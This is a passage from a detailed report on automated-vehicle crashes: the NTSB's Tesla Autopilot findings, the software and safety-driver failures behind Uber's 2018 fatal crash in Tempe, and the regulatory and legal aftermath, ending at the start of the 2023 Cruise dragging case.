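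| Culver City (report 2019) | The driver was inattentive and relied too much on the system; Autopilot's design let him disengage; he used it against Tesla's guidance | None listed |
| Mountain View (report 2020) | Autopilot steered into the gore area; the driver, probably distracted by a phone game, relied too much on it | Tesla's ineffective driver monitoring; the broken attenuator made his injuries worse |
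| Delray Beach (report 2020) | The truck driver failed to yield; the car's driver was inattentive because he relied too much on automation | Autopilot's design let him disengage; Tesla failed to limit the system to its ODD; NHTSA developed no way to verify such limits |

The Board found almost identical probable causes for the two Florida crashes but different contributing factors. In 2017 it linked Autopilot's design to the driver's overreliance. In 2020 it listed three contributors to the crash itself: the design, Tesla's failure to restrict the system, and NHTSA's failure to check. Between the two findings, the Board had told Tesla and NHTSA how to prevent a repeat.

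### The recommendation to enforce the ODD

When the Board adopted the Williston report, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that "system safeguards were lacking" (Fortune, 2017). The Board asked six manufacturers (Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo) to add safeguards that would restrict partial automation to the conditions it was designed for. It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that they had done so.

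By February 2021 the NTSB considered every manufacturer's response acceptable except Tesla's. In a statement the NTSB quoted, Tesla had told the agency that operational design domain (ODD) limits do not apply to a Level 2 system "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment".

Tesla's position has some merit. Ordinary cruise control works on any road, and few people think a car should refuse to turn it on in a village. A driver can also see ice or roadworks that don't appear on any map. But the argument assumes an attentive driver, which all four crashes lacked, and expects drivers to judge limits they can't see. US-27A is straight, wide and easy to drive, and a driver couldn't tell by looking at it that the car might not detect a truck from the side. The NTSB added that Tesla's view contradicts SAE International's standard, under which a Level 2 system has a limited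 ODD.

NHTSA (2018) replied that it had "no current plans" to develop a verification method. It would use its power over defects if it found a trend of safety defects or a system that did not perform as designed. The Board repeated the recommendation after Mountain View, and this time NHTSA (2020) gave its reasons:

- A system's operating conditions include speed, weather, light and traffic as well as road type.
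- Level 2 systems differ widely between manufacturers, and software updates keep changing them.
- Federal safety standards must by law be objective and practicable, and a standard covering all these systems might be impossible to write.
- Geofencing, which allows a function only on mapped roads, would make some tests harder, because the system would not engage on a closed test track.

These are good reasons not to attempt a single test for every condition, but much weaker reasons not to check road type, the condition that mattered in both Florida crashes and that Tesla's software had been using since at least 2016. NHTSA also argued that driver assistance relies on a fully attentive driver to manage the conditions, which is close to Tesla's argument. Yet, as the NTSB pointed out, NHTSA had already said in its enforcement guidance that a system may be an unreasonable safety risk if it fails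 to account for foreseeable situations in which a distracted driver must retake control. In 2020 NHTSA saw no need for a defect investigation into Autopilot, but it says a later investigation found a "critical safety gap" and led to a recall in December 2023.

A hard limit would have made each of the two men in Florida steer for himself, which would have given him more reason to watch the road. It might not have saved them, because the trucks would still have pulled out, and people who are steering also fail to see trucks.

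Ford later showed that such a limit is practical. Its BlueCruise system allows hands-free driving only on designated roads. The NTSB praised this restriction in 2026 because it does not depend on drivers following instructions. The version of BlueCruise that requires hands on the wheel still works on most roads with suitable lane markings.

In October 2021 Jennifer Homendy, by then chair of the NTSB, wrote to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, urging the company to act. According to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*, she wrote that Tesla had not responded to the 2017 recommendations. This is hard to reconcile with the Board's comments that February, which quoted Tesla's view of ODD limits. Homendy may have meant that Tesla had sent no formal response.

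Both ODD recommendations appear to still be open. In February 2021 the NTSB listed them as open and rated the responses from Tesla and NHTSA unacceptable. Its March 2026 report closed three other Williston recommendations, all about data from automated vehicles, but neither of these. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* shows one related closure, in September 2024, apparently of a request that two trade associations tell their members why such limits matter.

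## The Uber crash in Tempe, March 2018: what the system did

Uber's test cars already had the kind of limit that the NTSB wanted from Tesla. The automated driving system (ADS) in Uber's Volvo XC90s engaged only on routes the company had mapped in advance, although the safety driver had to judge rain and snow. One of these routes included N. Mill Avenue in Tempe, which Uber's test cars had driven about 50,000 times. When one of them struck and killed Elaine Herzberg there at 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, the road was dry and the car was within Uber's 45 mph limit. Uber allowed testing at night, so the car was inside its operational design domain (ODD).

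The explanation therefore lies in what the software did with its sensor data, which is unusually well documented. Uber gave investigators a playback of what the sensors had picked up. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the chief of staff of Uber's test division and a Volvo director as members of the group that examined the data, an example of the party system. Volvo's factory-fitted recorders confirmed the car's speed and movements, but only Uber's data showed how the software labelled Herzberg from moment to moment.

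### The last 5.6 seconds

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle east across the northbound lanes. The car was traveling north in the right-hand lane, so she was crossing its path from left to right. The table summarizes the NTSB's timeline of how the software classified her and where it predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
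| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (by radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (by lidar, as in all later rows) | Static | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
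| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Steering plan no longer possible; suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Sounds an alert; plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Safety driver takes the wheel |

When the system first detected Herzberg, the car was about 350 feet away and she was about 10 feet from the kerb of the central median. Radar and lidar send out their own signals, so darkness did not delay them. She becomes visible in the footage from the car's forward camera only about two seconds before impact.

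The car slowed from 44 to 39 mph because it was due to turn right at the next junction, not in reaction to the pedestrian.

The software planned only one manoeuvre around Herzberg before the emergency. When she was partly in the car's lane, 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer past her on the right. That would have been sensible if she had been stationary, but she was walking to the right, into the gap the car needed. Within 0.3 seconds the manoeuvre had become impossible.

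### How each new label erased her history

Uber's software predicted an object's path from the object's goal and its tracking history, the series of positions where the sensors had already located it. The goal depended on the object's class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane usually had the goal of continuing along that lane. The software used both the goal and the tracking history to generate several possible paths, then updated them with each new detection.

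When the software changed an object's class, it stopped using that object's past positions. It therefore treated Herzberg as a new object after each change and could not work out which way she was moving. The switch from radar to lidar had the same effect. Radar had estimated her speed 5.6 seconds before impact, but when the software used lidar to class her as "other" 0.4 seconds later, it had no velocity for her.

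A rule like this can be useful when, for example, an object's label changes from parked van to pedestrian. The sensors may have picked up someone stepping out from behind the van, and the van's history would not help predict where that person was going. But the rule works well only if labels rarely change by mistake. Herzberg's label changed several times in little more than a second, and each time the software discarded what it had just gathered about her movement.

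In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a post to a system safety mailing list, the safety engineer Ladkin (2019) pointed out that software designed this way could not apply the rule that any object on a collision course with the car is a danger, whatever it is. Ladkin thought that any decent process for identifying hazards would have caught the problem. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024), a study of responsibility for safety-critical AI, also found that each time the system changed an object's class, it lost the path information it needed for prediction.

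The history of Herzberg's positions would have been enough to predict the collision, as rough arithmetic with the NTSB's measurements shows. (The NTSB did not publish this calculation.) The northbound road was 51 feet wide at the crash site. Two through lanes of 13.6 feet each and a 4-foot bicycle lane leave about 20 feet for the left-turn lanes next to the median. Herzberg was about 10 feet from the median kerb 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds, she had just entered the left through lane, about 20 feet from the kerb. She had therefore covered about 10 feet in 1.7 seconds, a brisk walk of just under 6 feet per second. At that pace she would cross the 13.6-foot lane in about 2.3 seconds and reach the car's lane 1.6 seconds before impact. According to the recorded data, she was partly in that lane at 1.5 seconds.

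A straight line through two of her positions would thus have predicted her path well while the car was still 243 feet away, and the software could have drawn that line without identifying her as a pedestrian.

The system's predictions came mostly from the default for each class. It assigned no goal to an "other" object because there was no basis for predicting where an unknown thing would go. It treated the object's current position as fixed and ignored the object unless that position was directly in the car's path. This default would often be right, since many unidentified things near a road, such as bins and bushes, don't move. When the software classed Herzberg as a vehicle or a bicycle for long enough, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, parallel to the car. The system therefore alternated between predicting that she would stay still and predicting that she would move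 alongside the car, and neither prediction had her entering the car's lane.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software correctly predicted that she would be in the car's path, but it seems to have done so because she was already in the car's lane. It had again classified her as a bicycle and discarded her history, and there is no sign that it had predicted she would cross.

### Pedestrians away from crosswalks

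The software could also classify objects as pedestrians, but it never classified Herzberg as one. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the software could not recognise anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. Some of the NTSB's wording supports this, since the agency wrote that the system never classified her as a pedestrian "because she was crossing" where there was no crosswalk.

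According to the NTSB's final report, the software could identify pedestrians but did not assign them the goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk. It might still predict a crossing from a person's observed speed and direction if it continuously classed them as a pedestrian. On this account, the system failed in two ways. The classifier did not recognise Herzberg, which the NTSB put down to the general difficulty of identifying objects, and the prediction software did not assume that a pedestrian there might cross. The label may have kept changing because the outline of a person pushing a bicycle doesn't fit neatly into any of Uber's classes.

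The second failure is harder to excuse, because people often cross away from crosswalks. Bruce Landsberg, then the NTSB's vice chairman, noted in a statement on the crash that over 70% of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections. The nearest crosswalk on N. Mill Avenue was 380 feet north, and the next one south was 2,700 feet away. The median had signs telling pedestrians not to cross, but it also had bricks laid in an X shape that looked like a path. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash.

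Uber also knew that pedestrians might jaywalk, though its software's design did not account for it. The company taught its safety drivers to watch for jaywalkers and used motorised dummies to rehearse the situation on a closed course. Several safety drivers, including the one in the crash, told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the ADS was driving.

### Action suppression

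The software first predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had limited the ADS's braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), which takes off about 16 mph every second. It had also limited how quickly the deceleration could increase, known as jerk, to 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). If avoiding a collision would require exceeding either limit, the software treated the situation as an emergency.

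In an emergency, the ADS did not brake for the hazard straight away. It started what Uber called action suppression, a one-second period in which it held back planned braking while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The safety driver could take over during that second, but the system gave her no alert that it had begun. (IEEE Spectrum's article reported that it did alert her.) What happened after the second depended on whether the collision was still avoidable:

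- If braking within the limits could now prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed.
- If it could not, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. It did not brake hard merely to soften the impact.

In most real emergencies, the order of these steps meant that the ADS would wait for a second and then not brake hard. The software declared an emergency when braking within its limits could not prevent a collision. If the obstacle stayed in the car's path, driving towards it for another second would only increase the braking needed. The first option could therefore help only if the obstacle moved away or the software revised its estimate of the danger.

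Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced action suppression because it was worried about false alarms, in which the software detects a hazard that isn't there and makes the car brake or swerve violently. The worry was reasonable because, as Ladkin noted, a car that often brakes hard for no visible reason is likely to get hit from behind. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The figures don't show how many of these collisions followed unnecessary braking, but traffic behind the cars was a real source of risk. Ladkin found the wish to spare a chief executive a jerky test ride a less convincing reason for action suppression.

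This is a real case of the trade-off in Lin's example of braking for an animal. Uber chose a setting that favoured the people inside and behind the car over anyone in front of it, assuming the safety driver would handle real emergencies.

The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable. It objected to combining the delay with a design that did not brake hard once a crash had become unavoidable. The lack of hard braking is harder to justify than the delay, because by then the software had already spent a second checking whether the hazard was real.

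Uber had turned off Volvo's emergency braking system. Uber's own system could brake fairly hard in an emergency, but only under conditions that a real emergency would seldom meet. Some accounts simplify this to say that Uber had turned off emergency braking. An early one was the NTSB's preliminary report, which, according to METRO Magazine, relayed Uber's statement that emergency braking was not enabled while the car was under computer control, to reduce the potential for "erratic vehicle behavior". *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI safety and security, still describes emergency braking as disabled.

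### What braking could have achieved

The following calculation, which is not the NTSB's, uses the recorded speeds to estimate what earlier or harder braking would have done. It ignores the short delay before brakes take effect and assumes that Herzberg would still have been in the car's path.

The car was travelling at 44.6 mph, or 19.9 metres per second (m/s), 2.6 seconds before impact. It was about 50 m from the point of impact, based on the distance it covered from then on. Under Uber's limits of 5 m/s³ on jerk and 7 m/s² on deceleration, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum. During that time the car loses ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 m/s and travels about 26 m. It then needs another 15² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 16 m, to stop from the remaining 15 m/s. The total is about 42 m, so the car could have stopped about 8 m before the point of impact without exceeding either limit.

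At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car had slowed slightly to 43.2 mph and was about 22 m from the pedestrian. The table shows the results of braking from that point under different limits.

| Maximum braking | Jerk limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s² | 5 m/s³ (Uber's limit at the time) | Impact at about 35 mph |
| 7 m/s² | 20 m/s³ (Uber's later limit) | Impact at about 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² | None | Impact at 17 to 18 mph |
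| 9 m/s² | None | Stops after about 21 m |

The last row assumes the hardest braking the road surface would allow, which police measured at 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²). The car would then have stopped barely a metre short of Herzberg. But at 43 mph, each tenth of a second of brake lag adds nearly 2 m to the stopping distance, so in practice the car would probably still have hit her, though at a lower speed.

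The jerk limit made the largest difference. Under the original limit, the car reaches Herzberg before its braking reaches 7 m/s², so it hits her only 4 mph slower than it did in the actual crash. Raising the jerk limit alone lowers the impact speed by another 12 mph, to 23 mph. Because collision energy is proportional to the square of speed, an impact at 23 mph has about a third of the energy of one at 39 mph.

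When the one-second action suppression ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. Braking within Uber's original limits would then have reduced the speed by about a quarter of a mile per hour, so the decision not to brake hard to soften a crash made almost no difference to Herzberg by that point. The decision would have mattered only if the car had been free to brake 1.2 seconds before impact and to do so more sharply.

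### Volvo's disabled braking system

The XC90 came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. They worked whenever a person drove the car, but switched off automatically when Uber's ADS took over.

Volvo and Uber gave the NTSB two reasons for this. The companies' radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritise between the two systems if both sent braking commands. Ladkin thought there were good reasons to switch off one of two overlapping safety systems, because running both requires analysing all the ways they might interact, which can be an enormous task. But he also thought Uber should have used different radar frequencies.

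After the crash, Volvo simulated how its system would have responded. It ran 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle, based on video of the crash, and assumed that the driver did nothing. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before it. The car avoided her in 17 variations because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path. It hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

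Volvo was testing its own product, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a steady pace. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians. But independent tests support Volvo's result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, sent a standard 2017 XC90 at the speed of the Tempe car towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it. In Euro NCAP's tests, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 mph.

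Volvo's brakes would have come on only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected an emergency. Most of the difference in outcome therefore comes from Uber's system waiting at that point instead of braking. Volvo's system would also have warned the safety driver 2.3 seconds before the alert she actually got. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without replacing all of its capabilities, and that in some respects the ADS was worse at avoiding collisions than Volvo's production system.

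### Uber's changes after the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed most of the design choices that had mattered in Tempe:

- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed.
- It could give a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk.
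- Action suppression was gone. Uber had shortened the delay in stages before removing it.
- The car could brake in an emergency even if this would only reduce the force of the impact, and the jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³.
- Volvo's warning and emergency braking stayed on while the ADS was driving. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's braking command should take priority.

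At the NTSB's request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. Uber reported that the new software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian from about 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software predicted that she would cross into the car's path and began braking more than four seconds before impact, which would have prevented the crash.

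This is good evidence that the original sensors had collected enough information, because the new software used the same data. It is weaker evidence that the new software was safe, because Uber ran the test itself, on a single case that its engineers had already studied. The software also included other changes, some of which Uber had planned before the crash, so the result does not show which change made the difference.

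Uber also told investigators that removing action suppression had not led to more false alarms, though it had seen this only at speeds up to 25 mph. If that result held up, the delay had been unnecessary, at least in the new software. But the result did not show how often the software would have braked unnecessarily at 45 mph, the speed at which Uber had been testing in Tempe, where a car needs much more distance to stop.

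### Which functions failed

The system's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system reported no sensor faults and continued to track her until the car hit her. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* calls the crash a breakdown between perceiving and acting, made worse by weak oversight. This is fair, but it combines several failures that need different fixes.

The software never correctly labelled the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle. Better training data might have helped, but any classifier will get some objects wrong, so it would be more useful to make the rest of the system less dependent on the label.

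Prediction failed because it depended on how the software classified an object. Uber had chosen to discard an object's history whenever its classification changed, to treat unknown objects as static, and to ignore the possibility of pedestrians crossing between junctions. Each choice could be defended separately, but together they meant that the software could not anticipate Herzberg's path while it kept reclassifying her. This was the most serious failure, because a correct prediction at any time up to 2.6 seconds before impact would have let the car stop within its ordinary limits.

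The emergency response failed last. Braking harder and without delay could not have made up for all the lost time, but it could have made the impact much less severe. Ryan and colleagues examine how technical problems in developing an AI system can shift risk onto the people who operate it, and action suppression is a clear example. Uber could not yet trust its software to tell real emergencies from false ones, so it relied on the safety driver to do so, but she was looking down until about a second before impact.

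## The Uber crash in Tempe: the safety driver, the company and the state

A camera inside Uber's test car recorded how closely the safety driver was watching the road.

### What the cabin camera recorded

The car spent almost 39 minutes on public roads before the crash and was moving for 31.5 of them. The NTSB calculated from the video that the safety driver spent 34% of that moving time, nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for the car to travel about a third of a mile at the 45 mph limit. It happened on the same stretch of N. Mill Avenue where the car hit Elaine Herzberg on its next lap, about 23 minutes later.

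In the three minutes before the crash, the safety driver looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. The last one began six seconds before impact, just before the radar first detected Herzberg. The driver looked up with about one second left, too late to avoid the collision.

The bottom of the console was out of the camera's view, so the video does not show what she was looking at. It does show her taking a phone out of her backpack and putting it in that spot about 15 minutes before the drive. According to streaming records, her account played a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip. She told investigators that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the dashboard tablet on which safety drivers logged events. But the tablet's data contain no input from her in the last 19 minutes.

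Just before that, the software had alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could respond promptly to an alert, but in the emergency the alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact. If she had come to rely on alerts to know when to look up, she would have had trouble noticing a failure that came without one.

### How much time she had

An attentive driver might not have seen Herzberg as early as the radar detected her, because the car was still coming out of a curve and drivers in a curve mostly watch their own lane. The NTSB therefore also calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight part of the road, which the car did 3.9 seconds before impact, would have stopped in time. Overall, it estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and respond.

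The 1.9-second figure looks conservative. The car had about 74 m available and needed about 22 m to stop at the braking force police measured on that road. By rough arithmetic, a driver could have waited about 2.6 seconds after reaching the straight before braking fully and still stopped in time.

Visibility was better than it appears in the car's footage. Four nights after the crash, a police officer drove the same car towards a colleague in dark clothes who was holding a bicycle, and could see her from 637 feet away. The test was easier than real driving, since the officer was going 5 mph and knew someone would be there. Still, investigators at the scene found that the streetlights lit Herzberg's path well enough for a driver to follow her movements.

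### From two people in the car to one

When the safety driver began her training in 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, and the other used a laptop to note anything unusual for the engineers. In September and October 2017, Uber replaced the laptop with the tablet and gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. Uber told the NTSB that this allowed it to run more test cars. The safety driver had started in the laptop role and began training to work alone on October 25, less than five months before the crash.

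Logging an event on the tablet took only a tap or two, but the person watching the road now had to look away to do it. Uber had also lost a second person to watch the road, whose presence would have made it awkward for the driver to watch television. The company encouraged safety drivers to report colleagues who broke its rules. Nobody ever reported this driver, but once she was working alone, no colleague was in the car to see what she did.

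Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, blamed automation complacency both for the driver's inattention and for Uber's decision to cut the number of operators in the car from two to one. In his statement on the crash, he wrote that Uber had decided it could do without a dedicated observer because everything was going so well. Uber made this cut even though its software still held back braking in emergencies so that a human could take over.

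### The phone rule

Uber banned phone use behind the wheel and put it in the most serious category of offence, punishable by dismissal. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers checking cabin video caught 18 safety drivers breaking the rule. They dismissed nine and gave the other nine remedial training.

Managers seldom checked the video unless someone had reported a problem, and they kept records only when they found a violation, so nobody can say what share of safety drivers used their phones. But finding 18 cases with so little checking should have shown that the rule was not working on its own.

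The NTSB found no evidence that Uber had reviewed this safety driver's video before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times with the automated driving system (ADS) in control, had a clean disciplinary record, and had won an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The criteria were professionalism, collaboration and initiative, so she could have won it without anyone checking whether she watched the road.

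After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and cut the maximum time behind the wheel from ten hours to four per shift. It also installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. The cameras would almost certainly have flagged the driver for looking away for 26.5 seconds, more than 20 minutes before Herzberg died.

### Safety management systems

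Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also took on the safety manager's duties.

The NTSB compared this arrangement with a safety management system (SMS), a formal way of managing risk across an organisation that is standard in aviation. Uber fell short on all four parts of an SMS.

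| Part | Purpose | Uber before the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Sets out methods, procedures and who is responsible | No safety plan; drug-testing rules applied only sporadically |
| Safety risk management | Identifies where the organisation needs new or better controls | Turned off Volvo's emergency braking and removed the second person without adequate replacements |
| Safety assurance | Keeps checking that controls work and looks for new risks | Had cabin cameras but rarely reviewed the video |
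| Safety promotion | Builds a safety culture through training and communication | Put the phone rule in a general booklet, with no separate copy for safety drivers to sign |

Uber had some of each of the four components of a safety management system (SMS), including written rules, cameras and a three-week training course. But it made little use of what it learned in one area when making decisions in another. It seems to have handled the 18 phone violations as separate disciplinary cases. Under a working SMS, managers would have taken them as a sign that a control was failing, and as a reason to reconsider having only one person in the car.

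Uber's drug-testing policy required tests before employment, at random and after a crash. The safety driver never took one, even though her supervisor came to the scene. The NTSB found no sign that she was impaired, and the missed tests had nothing to do with the cause of the crash, but the agency took them as evidence that Uber did not enforce its own safety rules.

Uber later created a safety department independent of the teams developing and testing the cars, and hired people who had experience running a safety management system (SMS). It expected to have a full SMS in place by 2024. It is plausible that these changes would have helped in Tempe, but the evidence comes from experience in aviation and other industries, not from a comparison of companies testing automated cars.

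### Arizona's rules

Arizona had tried to attract companies like Uber by regulating them lightly. In December 2016 its Department of Transportation (ADOT) advertised that testing there required "no special permits or licensing", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Arizona Issues New Rules On Testing Self-Driving Cars*. The governor's 2015 executive order required only that someone, inside the car or elsewhere, be able to direct its movement if necessary.

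A second order, issued 17 days before the crash, added requirements for cars with nobody inside. Their developers had to state in writing that the cars could reach a minimal risk condition and met federal standards, although ADOT had no process for checking this. Companies that kept a person in the car had to follow only the laws that applied to everyone else. Uber always had someone in the car, so it never submitted a statement or an application, and the state, like the company, relied on the safety driver.

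Other states asked more of companies than Arizona did. California required a permit, training for safety drivers and crash reports. Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, had no guidance of its own when Herzberg died, but it issued guidance four months later. It asked companies testing above 25 mph to use either two people or one with enhanced training. Applying was voluntary, but all six companies testing there applied, and the state asked each of them for more information before granting a permit.

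The NTSB cautioned that nobody had studied whether such state rules improve safety. Requiring an application might not have stopped Uber, because the company could have listed its phone ban, training course and cabin cameras. Reviewers would have had to ask how often anyone watched the video. This supports the NTSB's recommendation that Arizona require applications and have experts evaluate each one.

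### The recommendations since 2019

The NTSB made six recommendations. It asked Arizona to require applications that include a plan for managing inattentive safety drivers, and to set up the expert group. It asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same, and it asked Uber to finish its SMS. The other two recommendations were for NHTSA, which was inviting developers to publish voluntary assessments of their own safety. The NTSB wanted NHTSA to make these assessments mandatory and to evaluate them, including whether each company adequately monitored its safety drivers.

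By late 2019 only 16 developers had submitted an assessment, though 62 held California testing permits at the start of that year. At the NTSB's public meeting on the crash, Board member Jennifer Homendy said of NHTSA that "they've put technology advancement here before saving lives" (AZPM, *Safety agency says distracted driver caused fatal Uber autonomous test vehicle crash*).

In its reply, NHTSA (2020) declined to require the assessments. It knew of no consensus among developers on how to judge them, and called the voluntary approach the "best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety. The lack of consensus is a reasonable argument against grading the software, but a much weaker one against asking whether a company has someone checking on its safety drivers, because asking that requires no new science.

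NHTSA still lists both recommendations as open. The NTSB closed the one to the state administrators' association in December 2020 and the one to Uber in April 2024, after another developer had acquired Uber's self-driving division. Closure does not necessarily mean that the recipient complied, because the NTSB can also close a recommendation when the response is unacceptable or events have made it moot.

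The two recommendations to Arizona also appear to be open, and the state has since taken a different approach. Its 2021 law on automated vehicles wrote "current processes" into statute, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment in Arizona*, a presentation by an ADOT official (Abruzzo, 2025). For testing with a person in the car, the Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles* requires a licensed driver who is able to take over, but it does not require a plan for keeping that driver attentive.

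The Arizona Legislature's act, *Autonomous vehicles* (2021), also limits the rules officials can add. Cities and counties may not impose their own requirements, and state agencies may not make rules that are "unreasonable or unduly burdensome". To suspend a vehicle's registration over safety, ADOT must determine that the vehicle "is not in safe mechanical condition" and endangers people. The Volvo in Tempe had no mechanical fault, but ADOT might be able to read the phrase more broadly, since the act also mentions corrections to the driving software and to how a company operates. Even so, a company can avoid suspension by certifying that it has fixed the problem, unless ADOT finds the certification untrue. In 2018 the governor had Uber's testing suspended eight days after the crash.

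Companies now file a form with ADOT, *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating WITH Driver*, before testing with a safety driver. They affirm that their cars comply with the law and that only trained, authorised people will operate them, and ADOT promises to contact applicants within 24 to 48 hours. Tesla filed its self-certification on September 19, 2025 and had approval within days, according to ABC15's *Tesla gains ADOT approval to test autonomous vehicles in Arizona* (2025). Abruzzo listed mandatory reporting as a possible next step.

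### One conviction

The NTSB's findings name four parties, but criminal prosecutors, who have to decide on individual guilt, brought charges only against the safety driver.

| Party | NTSB's finding | Criminal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Probable cause: distracted by her phone | Pleaded guilty to endangerment |
| Uber | Contributing: inadequate safety culture, including too little done about automation complacency | Prosecutor found no basis for charges |
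| Arizona | Contributing: ADOT's insufficient oversight of testing | None |
| Herzberg | Contributing: crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired | None |

In 2019 a local prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, The Nation Thailand reported. Tempe police had recommended a manslaughter charge against the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. In September 2020 prosecutors charged her with the lesser crime of negligent homicide, and she pleaded not guilty, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). She had told investigators that she was not using her phone.

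The case ended on July 28, 2023, when Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). A conviction for negligent homicide would have meant at least a year in prison, according to Scripps News. The plea agreement allowed the endangerment offence to become a misdemeanour.

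Arizona's 2021 law treats an engaged automated driving system as the driver when officials decide whether a car has broken traffic law. The law might not protect a safety driver in Vasquez's position today, because endangerment is an offence under the general criminal code rather than traffic law.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this pattern of blame a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

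One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a misleading indicator light led operators to think an open valve had closed. Another is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected after the plane lost reliable speed readings, and the pilots suddenly had to fly it by hand.

Much of what happened in Tempe fits this description. Uber built software that depended on a human in emergencies, then cut the number of people in each car from two to one and rarely checked on the one who remained. It had 254 safety drivers in Tempe, all prone to automation complacency, so it should have expected some to stop watching the road, and it already knew that some had. Landsberg called the crash "predictable and avoidable".

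There is still a good case for holding Vasquez responsible. Elish's argument concerns people with limited control, but Vasquez could have braked at any time. The operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Flight 447 had faulty information, whereas she had a clear view through the windscreen. Uber had trained her to look out for jaywalkers, and she knew it banned phones. Arizona law also forbade drivers to watch video. She put the phone in the console before leaving the garage, so it is hard to blame a gradual loss of attention. If complacency were a full excuse, safety drivers would be accountable for very little, and people like Herzberg, who never agreed to take part in a test, would have less protection.

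The NTSB described Vasquez's 26.5-second look as "deliberate engagement in visual distraction", but also called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Both can be true, since she chose to watch a show and dozens of uneventful trips may explain why that came to feel safe.

Blaming Vasquez does not require blaming Uber less. Elish's argument is therefore a weak defence of Vasquez, but a much stronger criticism of a process in which she alone faced charges. Her conviction may persuade other safety drivers to put their phones away, but it gives a company little reason to pay for a second person in the car or to review its video.

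## The Cruise pedestrian dragging in San Francisco, October 2023

In San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then drove another 20 feet with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries. Unlike Uber's car in Tempe, the robotaxi had no safety driver, and its software started it moving again before anyone at Cruise could intervene.

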